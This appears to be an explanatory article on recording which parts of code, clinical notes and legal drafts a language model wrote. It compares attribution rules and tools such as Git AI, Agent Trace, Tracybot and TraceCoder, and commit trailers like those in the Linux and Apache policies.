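# Tracking which parts of code, clinical notes and legal drafts were written by an AI model

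## What it means for part of a text to come from a model

People now write many working documents with large language models, programs that produce text or code on request. A programmer asks a coding assistant for a function and then adjusts it. Physicians use software that turns the recording of a visit into a draft note, and lawyers ask for a first version of an argument and rewrite half of it. The resulting text has mixed authorship. The model's passages alternate with the person's, or each has revised the other's wording, and a reader of the finished document can rarely tell which parts came from the model.

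Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from and what happened to it afterwards. Attribution, a narrower step, assigns a particular piece of text to a person or a model. Both ideas predate language models. Programmers have long wanted to know who wrote a given line of code, and researchers have traced the authorship of Wikipedia articles through their revisions. Text written by a language model usually appears under a person's name.

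People often don't need to know which parts of a document came from a model until long after it was written. Suppose a model drafts a document, one person edits it, and a second person reviews and approves it. If someone finds an error months later, they may need to know whether it was in the model's draft or introduced by the edit, and whether the reviewer read that passage. The answers depend on what records the software kept and on what people mean when they say a passage came from the model.

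### Code, clinical notes and legal briefs

Programmers keep most code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores successive versions of every file. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author's name, a date and a short message. A diff shows what a commit changed by listing the lines that differ between two versions. The blame command prints each line of the current file beside the commit that last modified it. According to Git's manual, the output has no information about deleted or replaced lines.

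For a clinical note, software records the conversation between clinician and patient, a model drafts a note from the recording, and the clinician corrects the draft and approves it into the medical record. The approved version is the signed note. Lawyers usually exchange a legal brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, as a word-processor file. The closest equivalent to a diff in that file is tracked changes, a feature that marks each insertion and deletion with the editor's name until someone accepts or rejects it.

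By default, these systems identify the person who saved the change. If a lawyer pastes a model's paragraph into a brief with tracked changes on, the paragraph appears under the lawyer's name. Likewise, in the sample output of whogitit, a small open-source tool that marks model-written lines of code, the ordinary author column has one programmer's name beside every line, including those the model generated.

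An edit is a single insertion, deletion or replacement. A span is a continuous stretch of text that receives one attribution, and it can range from a few characters to a line or a sentence.

### Origin, last touch and share

Suppose a model drafts this sentence in a clinical note: "The patient reports chest pain when climbing stairs at home." The clinician changes "reports" to "denies" and signs the note. Nine of the ten words still come from the model, but the clinician's edit reversed the meaning, so it is unclear which of them wrote the sentence.

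One rule credits a span of text to whoever wrote it first, so a sentence first written by a model counts as the model's. *TokTrack* (2017), a dataset built from the revision history of the English Wikipedia, applies this rule to tokens, which are single words or punctuation marks. When one editor deletes a passage and another restores it, the tokens are still credited to the person who first wrote them.

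Another rule credits a span to whoever changed it most recently, so a sentence drafted by a model and edited by a clinician counts as the clinician's. Git blame applies this rule to lines of code. Well before coding assistants existed, Meng, Miller and colleagues pointed out in *Mining Software Repositories for Accurate Authorship* that the author of the last commit gets credit for an entire line even after changing only a small fraction of it. When a model is involved, the rule can give too much credit to either the person or the model. A programmer who corrects one character in a generated line gets credit for the whole line, and a coding agent that renames a variable throughout a file gets credit for every line that contains it.

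The remaining rule divides credit among the contributors. Meng and colleagues define each developer's weight in a line as the fraction of its characters attributed to that developer, so a line might be 30% Alice's, 20% Bob's and 50% Jim's. The AI share is the same kind of fraction, with a model as one of the contributors. In the clinical sentence, nine out of ten words came from the model, so the AI share is 90%.

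That figure applies only when counting words. Meng and colleagues compare versions character by character. Because "reports" and "denies" share an "e" and a final "s", this method counts only four of the sentence's 59 characters as new and puts the model's share at 93%. If the sentence were a line of code, whogitit would count it as 100% "AI involvement", because its formula includes lines that a person modified as well as those left unchanged. An AI share is therefore almost meaningless without a stated unit and rule for counting edited text.

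None of these percentages shows that the edit reversed the meaning of the content. A colleague who opens the signed note will read that the patient has no chest pain on the stairs, and that statement is entirely the clinician's. In code, an even smaller edit can change the meaning. A programmer can change what a program does by adding one character to turn "less than" into "less than or equal to".

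A crude rule is good enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to ask about the current wording of a line should probably start with the last person to touch it, and a manager who wants to know how much text a model supplies needs the model's share of the total. But tracing an error requires knowing the order of events. Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, argues that a binary label of "human" or "AI" cannot explain how successive proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped the same passage. Adding a category for mixed text helps only a little. In Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposed format for recording attribution in code, "mixed" covers both model output that a person edited and human code that a model edited. It would cover the clinician's sentence and also the reverse case, in which the clinician typed the sentence and a model swapped the verb.

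### The choice of unit

Attributing the clinical sentence by origin gives a different author than attributing it by last touch, because two authors worked on the sentence and it is counted as a single unit. Most of the difference disappears if each word is its own unit.

| Rule | Whole sentence as the unit | Each word as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Model | Model for nine words, clinician for "denies" |
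| Last touch | Clinician | Model for nine words, clinician for "denies" |
| Share (in words) | 90% model | 100% model for nine words, 0% for "denies" |

This is the case for fine units. The tool *cregit* applies blame to the tokens of source code instead of its lines, because line-level blame hides earlier changes to other parts of the same line. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, go further down. At Google they observe the origin of individual changed bytes (a byte holds about one character of English text) while the programmer works, and then project those marks onto the lines and functions of the final version. For a line ℓ they define

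AIShare(ℓ) = informative bytes attributed to AI features ÷ all informative bytes in ℓ

where informative bytes are, roughly, those with a usable record of origin. When a warning from a code checker covers several lines, it inherits a mean weighted by length. A 20-byte line that is all the model's and a 60-byte line that is all the programmer's give 25%, where a plain average of the two lines would give 50%. Even this record loses something, since the study pools short completions, chat answers and the work of agents into one AI category.

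Authorship is harder to track correctly for small units of text, because software must repeatedly decide which piece of the new version continues which piece of the old. Short pieces give it little information for matching. If a "the" disappears from one sentence and another appears in the next, it may or may not be the same word, moved. *TokTrack* describes algorithms that lose track of tokens, then treat them as deleted and replaced by "new" tokens with the same spelling. The algorithms then wrongly credit these tokens to whoever made that revision.

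Some of these decisions can't be settled from the text alone. In Xiao's example, an editor may correct a misspelt word, or delete it and independently write a replacement, and the versions before and after are identical either way. Similarly, the history of "denies" begins with the model if the word is a correction of "reports", but with the clinician if it is a new word in the same place. The second reading is an unstated assumption of the table above. Xiao's own system, Reactant, has the AI agent declare such links between old and new text as it edits, and checks that the declared edits reproduce the new text. That check rules out inconsistent declarations but does not prove that a declared link is true.

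Larger units are easier to follow. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, tracks French Wikipedia by the sentence, which keeps the content readable and the number of records manageable. Two sentences count as the same one if the distance between them is at most 0.5, where

d = 1 − 2M / (|a| + |b|)

and M is the number of matching characters, |a| and |b| the lengths of the two sentences. The clinician's edit leaves 55 characters matched between a sentence of 60 and one of 59, so d is about 0.08. The sentence would easily keep its identity, with one update by the clinician on its record. A harmless paraphrase would score much higher than this reversal of meaning, because the distance is purely a matter of spelling.

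Tracking by sentence can misattribute text, though, when an editor splits a sentence in two. Joubert's method records the split as an update and an addition, so a clinician who puts a full stop in the middle of a long generated sentence is credited with writing one half. The method records a merger of two sentences as an update and a deletion. Joubert also notes that the threshold of 0.5 has not yet been calibrated against annotated data.

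The coarsest unit is the whole document or the whole commit. A label on a whole document survives any amount of editing, but it is of little help to someone who doubts one citation in a forty-page brief. Commits are also too coarse, because people often commit only after several rounds of prompting and typing. One programmer interviewed in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) found it "annoying" that uncommitted work became interleaved with new model output and was difficult to separate later.

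### Questions that origin does not answer

Even attributing every character correctly would not show whether the text is right. If the patient complained of pain on the stairs, the model's draft was correct and the clinician's edit introduced an error, but if the patient said there was no pain, the edit corrected the model's mistake. The attribution is the same in both cases, and only a recording of the visit, if one still exists, can show which happened. Cursor excludes both code quality and legal ownership from the aims of *Agent Trace*.

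Responsibility for a text is separate from who wrote it, and in medicine it falls on whoever signs. CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Under its guidance, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a handwritten signature signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". A clinician who works with a scribe must sign the entry but need not document who transcribed it. A revision dated July 2025 also requires a clinician's signature to authenticate records that artificial intelligence has transcribed, as LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports. For Medicare's purposes, the clinician is therefore responsible for all ten words of the sentence, including the nine that a model wrote. These rules are conditions for payment, and a court deciding a negligence claim would consider other questions.

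A signature is also weak evidence that anyone read the text with care. Edits are unreliable evidence too, although whogitit's documentation presents the distinction between untouched and modified lines as a way to separate code that someone "reviewed and refined" from code that someone accepted wholesale. A clinician can change one verb without reading the next paragraph, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves the text unchanged. Showing that someone reviewed a passage therefore requires a separate record.

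The wording of a sentence and the idea in it can come from different sources. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) separate the author of the words from the contributor of the insight, meaning the substantive point that a sentence makes. They study peer reviews, in which scientists criticise each other's papers. A reviewer may find a flaw and have a model polish the wording, in which case the words are the model's but the criticism is human. A model may also add a criticism of its own while expanding a reviewer's short list into a full report. Zou and colleagues label each model-written sentence as human, hybrid or AI, depending on whether its meaning follows fully, partly or not at all from what the person supplied. The scheme would transfer fairly naturally to a legal argument, but it fits a clinical note less well because much of the substance comes from a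 third party, the patient.

### Where evidence of origin comes from

Evidence about who wrote a span can come from a record made during the writing, from a declaration, or from the finished text itself.

An authoring-time record is a log that a tool keeps as each edit happens. With Git AI, for instance, coding agents mark the lines they have just written, so the tool doesn't have to guess authorship from style. Any such log is limited to the edits the tool can observe. Xiao's system records a change made outside the tool as manual, whether the author typed it or pasted it from somewhere else, so it would record a paragraph copied from a chatbot in a browser the same way as the author's own typing.

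A declaration is a statement, made by a person or a tool, that a model took part. In code it may be a trailer such as "Assisted-by", which is a labelled line at the end of a commit message. In a court filing it may be a sentence disclosing that a model was used. Declarations require little technology and can cover work done in any program, but a person who makes one has to remember what the model did and be willing to admit it. Most also apply to a whole commit or document, so they seldom show whether a model wrote a particular span.

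A detector is a program that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, so this kind of inference needs no cooperation from the writer. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that software can later recognise, and the model's operator must set it up in advance. Detectors can work on a document, on a sentence or, as in the *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026), on single tokens and spans. Tran and colleagues instead rely on records made during authoring, partly because finished code may contain model output that developers have edited, partly rewritten or mixed with their own code. The clinical sentence is an extreme case of this difficulty, because "denies" is the ordinary word in such a note and a clinician or a model could equally well have written it.

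## How coding tools record which lines the model wrote

A coding agent changes a project through tool calls. The model outputs a request for an action, such as writing a file or running a command, and the program around the model carries it out. Software can compare the files just before and just after a call and credit the difference to the agent.

Developers want such a record for their own use. In interviews by Exarhakos and colleagues, one programmer asked for a tool that would show which code was handwritten, which was generated, and which prompts produced it. Git AI and Tracybot try to do this. Agent Trace defines a file format for such records, and TraceCoder records an agent's revisions in finer detail.

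### From a tool call to a Git note

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git. When installed, it registers hooks with each supported agent. A hook is a command that another program runs automatically at a fixed point. According to Git AI's version 1.0 announcement, one hook saves a checkpoint just before the agent edits a file and marks everything changed since the previous checkpoint as the person's work. Immediately after the edit, a second hook saves another checkpoint and marks the new changes as the agent's.

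A checkpoint is a diff against the one before it, and it stays on the developer's machine. When the developer commits, the tool reduces the checkpoints to an authorship log, which lists the line ranges that each agent session wrote in each file. It attaches this log to the commit as a Git note, a short text that Git stores beside a commit without changing it. The notes have their own place in the repository, refs/notes/ai, and travel to the shared server along with the code. A simplified note looks like this:

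```
src/invoice.py
  session_1  1-8,10-21
  session_2  9
src/tax.py
  session_2  1-14
---
(for each session: agent, model, human author, link to the conversation)
```

Here one session wrote most of the first 21 lines of invoice.py and another wrote line 9. The note doesn't list a line 22, so if the same commit added one, no agent reported writing it.

The line numbers are valid only for that commit, because later edits can move lines up or down. To label a line in the current file, Git AI first runs ordinary blame, which returns the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit. It then checks whether the note on that commit lists that number. For example, if line 57 of the current file was line 12 in that commit, Git AI looks for 12 in the note. The method therefore credits the last touch, as defined in the previous section. Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*,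 an early list of supported features, confirms that credit for a line passes to the latest editor, whether a person edits an agent's line or an agent edits a person's.

Programmers also rewrite history, which is harder for these tools to handle. Git names each commit by a hash, a code computed from the commit's content and ancestry, and ties notes to that name. A rebase replays a branch's commits on top of newer work, a squash combines several commits into one, a cherry-pick copies a commit to another branch, and an amend replaces the latest commit with a corrected version. All four create commits with new names, while the notes remain attached to the old ones.

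Git AI repairs its attribution notes after Git rewrites or copies commits. For a rebase, it saves the attributions from the end of the original branch, then goes through the new commits in order and writes a note for each. For a squash, it merges the notes, and for a cherry-pick, it copies the attributions of the inserted lines. After an amend, it combines the old note with the developer's additions. Git AI reports a usual delay of 5 to 100 milliseconds.

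Git AI's first step needs no heuristics, or rules of thumb, because agents report their own lines. The project describes the whole process as free of heuristics, but if a developer reorders or adjusts code while resolving a conflict during a rebase, Git AI matches the result back to the agent's original text. This requires working out which new line continues which old one, the same problem as in tracking authorship on Wikipedia.

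Git AI has also changed how it observes these operations. Version 1.0 replaced the git command with a wrapper, and its stated goals ruled out a background process. Cunniffe explains in *Git AI Everywhere* that even a small slowdown in Git bothered developers and that a version built on Git's own hooks performed much worse. Since version 1.2, the tool has run in the background and matched checkpoints to commits afterwards.

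Git AI's home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, carries the notice "Git AI is now part of OpenAI". Four Signals' news digest *Same mission, bigger stage* (13 September 2026) reports that OpenAI hired the founders to help show that its coding agent, Codex, earns back its cost. Git AI also tracks Codex's rivals, including Claude Code and Cursor, so OpenAI now owns a tool that companies use to compare Codex with its competitors. The extension's code is public, so outsiders can at least inspect its rules.

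### What a developer sees

Most users see these records as a coloured margin in their editor. An "AI blame" view marks the lines that an agent wrote, names the agent, and usually lets the user return to the conversation. Git AI has such a view, and Cursor sells one called Cursor Blame on its enterprise plan. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares the two with an add-on called PromptTrace, which links a line to the single prompt that introduced it, while Git AI and Cursor Blame link it to a whole session and show a summary of that session.

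Git AI also prints a bar after each commit. In the sample output in its *git-ai* repository, the bar attributes 6% to the developer, 92% to the agent and 2% to a "mixed" category. The paid version totals these figures by team and by pull request (a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code) and shows them alongside the agents' cost. Every labelling error described below carries over into these totals, and a reader of the dashboard can't see which lines the totals came from.

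### Agent Trace

Agent Trace is a file format meant to let one company's tools read records made by another company's agent. Cursor published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January 2026. con/serve's *git ai*, a guide for research software projects, lists Cognition (the maker of the agent Devin), Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's backers.

An Agent Trace record identifies a revision of the code and lists files. Under each file it lists conversations, and under each conversation the line ranges it produced, for example lines 42 to 67. A range can carry one of four contributor types: human, ai, mixed or unknown. The "unknown" type is useful when a tool has no evidence of who wrote a range. Git AI's first hook, by contrast, attributes every change since the last checkpoint to the person, even if no one saw a person type it.

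To look up a line, the software runs blame to find the revision that last touched it, fetches the trace for that revision and file, and finds the range that contains the line. Like all last-touch rules, this fails if a developer re-indents an agent's line, because blame then returns the developer's commit and the lookup never reaches the trace containing the agent's conversation.

Each range may also have a content hash, a short code computed from its text. If the range moves to another file unchanged, software can recognise it by computing the hash of the text there. But changing any character changes the hash. If someone corrects a typo in a 26-line range, software can't use the range's original hash to find it again, unless the tool also hashed smaller pieces.

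Cursor's Agent Trace specification lets implementers store traces wherever they choose, including in local files, Git notes or a database. It also doesn't define how to handle rebases and merges, and Cursor expects implementations to try different approaches. Rebases are less of a problem in Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, because a record can refer to a change identifier that stays the same through a rebase. But most projects use Git, where Agent Trace records need something like Git AI's rewriting machinery. Two tools that both comply with the format could disagree about every line on a rebased branch. The specification comes with a reference implementation but no test of accuracy.

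### Linking lines to prompts, and parts of lines to failed tests

Tracybot is designed instead to explain why a line exists. A developer often discusses a change with an agent over several messages and then writes "go with the first option", so the last prompt alone explains little. Tracybot groups the planning prompts, the final prompt and the agent's replies into a unit that Albu and colleagues call a Tasklet. With Claude Code and Codex, it counts up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning prompts.

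The tool records edits in a similar way to Git AI. It saves a hidden snapshot of the project just before the agent edits and another just after, so the difference between them contains only the agent's changes. At commit, it drops the snapshots for edits that touched none of the committed files and links the rest to the commit with a Git note. It works out who wrote each line only when a developer opens the view, by replaying the file's history. Developers can still see a line's earlier Tasklets after a later one changes it, which isn't possible with a blame lookup or a single line range. The tool stores the conversations in the repository with the code, whereas Git AI stores them elsewhere to stop personal data and passwords from leaking into Git.

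Tracybot also handles people's edits differently. It compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a similarity score from machine translation research. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold users can change, the block stays attributed to the agent. This is meant to keep the attribution when a person only reformats or renames code, and remove it when they substantially rewrite the block.

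Albu and colleagues evaluated Tracybot with a focus group of seven people and a survey of 24, of whom 19 had at most two years of professional experience. The survey participants didn't use the tool but looked at screenshots of five attribution scenarios. In four of the scenarios, more than 83% agreed with the tool's label. On a six-point scale, 17 of the 24 rated the interface at least 4 for intuitiveness, and 21 rated the Tasklet at least 4 for how clearly it showed the developer's intent. The survey measures whether the labels seem reasonable to mostly junior developers, which helps when choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure how often the tool mislabels lines in real work. Some participants also found the choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that a model wrote and a developer later modified.

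*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program, generates tests for it, runs them and repairs the code, for up to six rounds. A database stores each piece of the program with the failed test that caused its latest revision and the model's explanation.

Each piece has a position key instead of a line number. The key is a string, and sorting the keys alphabetically puts the pieces in order. The first piece gets the key V and the next one gets k. A piece inserted between them later gets c, which sorts between V and k because the computer puts capitals before lowercase letters. The other pieces keep their keys, whereas inserting a line changes the number of every line below it. When the agent modifies or moves a piece, the database keeps the old row, marks it as disabled and gives the new row a pointer to it. The keys can identify parts of a line, although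 the pieces in the paper's worked example are several lines long.

The evaluation used 30 small Python tasks, such as converting Roman numerals. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the only model, 20 tasks ran to completion, and on average 20.7% of the pieces had a recorded repair. With Grok-3-beta writing code and DeepSeek-V3 writing tests, the average over all 30 tasks was 30%. Both figures measure how much history the system stored, not whether it is correct. The models sometimes wrote tests with wrong expected answers, and a repair made to pass such a test is recorded with a false reason. In the second set of results, seven of the 18 tasks that needed no repair round show a repair history for a quarter of their pieces, even though by the paper's definition a piece that nobody revised has none.

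TraceCoder has no label for a human author, but line-based tools could adopt its way of preserving identity through edits.

### One function and four events

Suppose an agent writes this function in a new file and the developer commits it.

```
 1  def invoice_total(items, customer):
 2      total = 0
 3      for item in items:
 4          if item.quantity > 0:
 5              total += item.price * item.quantity
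 6      if customer.is_member:
 7          total = apply_discount(total, customer.level,
 8                                 customer.region)
 9      total = round(total, 2)
10      return total
```

The developer changes the 0 in line 4 to a 1 and commits again. This one-character edit drops every item bought singly from the bill. Then a formatter, a program that adjusts layout to a house style, moves the line break in lines 7 and 8 to just after the opening bracket, and the developer commits the result. Finally, the developer uses a rebase on their own computer to squash the three commits into one. Git's ordinary blame now credits all ten lines to the developer.

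| Design | Line 4 | Lines 7 and 8 | After the squash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git AI | Person | Person, or possibly the agent in newer versions | Merged note with the remaining agent lines |
| Agent Trace | Up to the tool that writes the trace | Up to the tool; no type for a formatter | No trace for the new commit unless a tool writes one |
| Tracybot | Person or agent, depending on the size of the compared block | Agent | Same labels, through merged snapshots |
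| TraceCoder | New piece that inherits the history of the old one | Same as line 4 | No effect, since the database is separate from Git |

Git AI's first note attributes lines 1 to 10 to the agent's session. The developer's edit takes line 4 out of that range. Under the checkpoint rule, the formatter's change to lines 7 and 8 also counts as the person's if no agent is running at the time, although Git AI's *Changelog* mentions a later test for reformatting that may cover this case. If the rule applies as documented, the merged note reads "1-3,5-6,9-10", and the agent has seven of the ten lines. If the agent had run the formatter as a command, lines 7 and 8 would have stayed attributed to the agent.

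Squashing the commits breaks Agent Trace's lookup, because Git blame returns the new commit and the existing traces refer to the old ones. The content hash could still identify the agent's lines, but a single hash over all ten lines no longer matches after the edit to line 4.

Tracybot's answer for line 4 depends on a detail. BLEU takes the new text and computes the share of its single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four tokens that also occur in the old text. Where old and new are equally long, the score is

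BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are those four shares. If punctuation marks count as separate tokens, line 4 has seven tokens, and the shares after the edit are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4. The score is 0.64, below the threshold, so the line becomes the developer's. But Git usually shows a change together with three unchanged lines on each side. Over lines 1 to 7, the same edit scores 0.94 and the agent keeps the line. The paper defines the compared block as a Git hunk without specifying whether the unchanged lines count. Like the spelling distance in the previous section, the score ignores the edit's effect, here on the customer's bill.

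The formatter did not change the tokens in lines 7 and 8, so this method gives a score of 1. The AI share of the finished function's lines is therefore 70% under Git AI's documented rule and 90% or 100% under Tracybot's.

TraceCoder's entries in the table are hypothetical because only the agent makes edits in its loop. Its scheme would preserve the order of events on line 4, which someone investigating the incorrect bill needs to know, but it would require a new field for who made each change.

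### Edits that the tools do not see

An agent can change files without calling an editing tool. For example, it might write and run a short script that alters two hundred files, or run a command that generates a database migration, which is a file of instructions for restructuring a database. Cursor's specification attributes such code to the agent and suggests that a tool save the files before and after the script runs and compare them. Git AI also hooks the agent's shell commands. Its changelog gives the example of a generated migration, which Git AI attributes to the agent's session and records with the exact command that produced it.

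A before-and-after comparison attributes every change made while a command runs to the agent. If a developer saves a file during a two-minute command, a simple version of this method would count that edit as the agent's. Calling the agent the author also means less when a command generates the code, because a migration generator writes the same file whether a person or an agent types the command.

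Tools that rely on hooks cannot record code from agents that lack them. Git AI has supported Codex only since 10 February 2026, through hooks that Codex provides. Before then, code from Codex would have been committed without an agent's name. Even with supported agents, running sessions and editors may need a restart before the hooks take effect, according to Git AI. Git AI's early feature list also excludes tab completion, in which a model finishes a line while the programmer types.

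Some agents work on a remote server and commit under their own account. When such a commit has no note, Git AI labels it by matching its email address or username to those of known agents. This method can't separate a person's lines from the agent's within the commit.

Support can also break without anyone noticing. According to the changelog for one Git AI release, Copilot's command-line agent had switched to new tool names, the Codex desktop app had added prefixes to its names, and Cursor had introduced a new editing tool. Each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. A team checking its dashboard during that period could have seen the AI share fall and concluded that developers were using agents less.

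Most of these failures lead to an undercount of the model's text, because text that no hook reports appears to be human-written. This includes code pasted from a chatbot in a browser. If Git AI credits a line to an agent, the agent probably wrote it or last changed it, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that a person did. Byte-level logs, such as those Tran and colleagues used at Google, record edits in finer units but still contain only what the authoring tools report.

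### Which gaps remain

Git AI's early feature list is undated but seems to predate version 1.0, because it rules out copying and pasting, which the developers announced as working in that version. Comparing the list with later documentation shows which problems the developers have since addressed.

| Operation | Early list | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting an agent's lines | Loses attribution | Preserved since version 1.0 |
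| Setting work aside and restoring it (stash and pop) | Loses attribution | Preserved |
| Formatters | Break attribution | Test added for reformatting by several users |
| Undo and redo | Lose attribution | No fix in the changelog |
| Moving or renaming a file with Git | Loses attribution | Still a known gap |
| Replacing an object with git replace | Preserved | Known gap |
| Merging on a website | Needs extra setup | Still treated as a separate case |

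Git AI also added git replace to its list of gaps, after first listing it as working. This rarely used command makes Git read one stored object in place of another. The list also includes filter-branch, which rewrites a project's whole history. Copying is less settled than the table suggests, because copy detection had left stretches of code without data and a later release removed it from one of the tool's comparisons.

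If a developer deletes lines that an agent wrote and then restores them with undo, a tool that only compares states of the file saved at intervals may mistake the restored lines for new typing. *TokTrack* solves the equivalent problem on Wikipedia by crediting restored words to their first author, but it can search every saved revision. A tracker that takes a checkpoint only before and after an agent's edits has fewer states to compare.

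Merges on a website probably matter most in practice. Many teams approve changes on GitHub or a similar service, whose "squash and merge" button creates the final commit on the service's server rather than on the developer's machine, where Git AI runs. The early list therefore requires a separate automatic job on the server to rebuild the note. This step has gone wrong too. According to the changelog, several teams lost notes or got incorrect ones after squash merges and after merges from forks (copies of a project under another account). Git AI has since fixed the reported cases and added tests for them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to check whether provenance survives review and integration. That seems sensible, because a merged commit with a missing note looks the same as one written entirely by hand.

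Tools can also lose attributions at scale. In repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, developers' machines try to update the shared notes at the same time, and the server rejects some of the updates. Git AI now offers a separate database for customers with such repositories. Some teams also lost attributions when the tool was under heavy load. Git AI's developers then rewrote the code that moves notes and added a fuzzer, a program that tries random sequences of Git operations to find errors.

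### How accurate the labels are

No one appears to have published an independent accuracy test of Git AI, Cursor Blame, Tracybot or any similar tracker. Such a test would need to compare the tool's labels, after a few weeks of ordinary edits and merges, with a reliable record of who typed what, perhaps from screen recordings. The answer to "How accurate is Git AI?" on Git AI's home page describes how the tool works but gives no error rate. Its changelog lists fixes for past errors but doesn't show how often they occurred.

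A blame-based tracker has to follow a line through later commits before it can look up who wrote the line. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested three methods for this step on open-source projects. One author read the later history of 299 lines, without seeing the methods' results, and recorded whether and when each line changed.

The best method used a reverse form of Git blame that follows lines through moves and renames. Of the line modifications it reported, 98.7% were real, and it found 92.8% of the lines that had changed. Another method looked for each line at its original line number. Only 35.9% of its reported modifications were real, and it overstated how often lines change by a factor of about 2.4. A line number stored in an authorship record is therefore of little use without the commit it belongs to and a good way of following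 the line from there. The designs of Git AI and Agent Trace include both.

Reverse blame can confuse a line with an identical one elsewhere in the same file. Short lines, such as a closing bracket or "return total", are often repeated in code. Of the 34 changed lines that the best method missed, 24 had a duplicate in the same file, compared with 19 of the 99 that it found.

These percentages don't apply directly to Git AI. Rahman and colleagues tested reverse blame, which runs forwards from an old version, while Git AI runs blame backwards from the current version. They also chose files with histories short enough for one person to read in full, which probably made the task easier. They checked only whether a line had changed, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the line's first label was correct.

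### Whether someone can alter the record

Developers control the machines that hold these records until they reach the shared server. A developer who wants their work to look handwritten can switch the hooks off or paste the model's code from a browser. Developers can also have an agent retype lines they already wrote if they are under pressure to show that they use AI. A person could also run the checkpoint command that marks lines as an agent's, because it is an ordinary program.

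The record can also be changed later. Albu and colleagues point out that adding a Git note does not change the commit or its hash. The hash therefore does not protect the note, and someone with permission to update the notes can replace "1-10" with "1-3" without changing the commit. A cryptographic signature on the commit would not reveal the change either, because it does not cover the note. Agent Trace's content hashes don't help, because they identify text but do not authenticate the label beside it.

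Git's existing ways of recording identity were not designed to track which lines a model wrote. Morrison notes, in a draft proposal for an internet standard on commit identity, that a sign-off line contains whatever the committer types. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, but it shows which key signed the commit, not whether a model wrote a particular line.

One proposed remedy is an attestation, a structured statement that identifies a commit by its hash. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, defines one with fields for the author, the model, the agent's instructions and any human approval. If a trusted party signs the statement, readers can detect later tampering, but not entries that were false when signed, because the signature is valid whether or not the entries are true.

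A signed statement also fits poorly with the way programmers use Git. Git AI has to rewrite its notes after every rebase and squash, so its records must be editable. A signed statement tied to one commit's hash does not cover the new commit that a squash creates, so someone would have to issue another. The server that performs the merge is the natural place to do that, and individual developers have less control there. But the server would still depend on what each developer's machine had reported about the lines.

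## Labels that people and tools add to code changes

The cheapest way to record a model's part in a piece of code is to say so in a trailer at the end of the commit message. The developer can type this line, a coding agent can write it along with the rest of the message, or the code editor can append it automatically. The developer who committed the invoice function in the previous section might have written this:

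```
Add invoice totals

Sum the items, apply the member discount and round the result.

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva
```

Git stores the message inside the commit, so a trailer is copied along with the code without extra setup, and altering it changes the commit's hash. Git notes have neither advantage. A rebase normally copies the message, including the trailer, to the new commit.

The trailer applies to a whole commit rather than to specific files or lines. If the developer commits a generated function together with a handwritten fix, the label covers both. Small commits help because a reader can run blame on a line and check whether its commit has a trailer. In the invoice example, the developer made the one-character edit to line 4 without the model and committed it separately, so blame on line 4 would correctly show a commit with no trailer. Once the developer squashes the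 three commits into one and keeps the trailer, blame shows a commit marked "Assisted-by: LLM" for all ten lines. Someone investigating the incorrect bills would then probably suspect the model of the developer's error.

### The Linux and Apache rules

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors send changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the kernel (a subsystem) review them. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, pushed for a written policy on AI tools at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin promised to write the rules down but not to enforce them. They shipped with Linux 7.0. As in Levin's *[PATCH] README*, an earlier draft, the trailer named the agent and the model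 version, followed by any specialised checking tools:

Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]

Linux kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this trailer, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The sign-off thus identifies who is responsible for the code, while "Assisted-by" describes where it came from. A sign-off is only typed text, so the ban works only if the agent obeys it or the developer notices a sign-off the agent added.

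The Apache Software Foundation oversees many open-source projects. Its unofficial draft, *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, suggests adding a "Generated-by" line to the commit message, a convention that projects may adopt or change. The draft advises developers to name the actual tool in this line, such as GitHub Copilot, because the name helps with later analysis of where the code came from. If AI played a significant role, the draft says developers should also add an "Apache-ai" line. In its example, this line explains that the model wrote the function signature and connection logic, while a person wrote the error handling.

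A reviewer would learn much more from that sentence than from "Assisted-by: LLM", although software can't easily turn it into line ranges. The draft is less helpful on mixed authorship. Its sample message for code that a person edited heavily has no "Generated-by" trailer and mentions Copilot only in the description, so a program that searched for the trailer would miss that commit.

### The dispute over naming models

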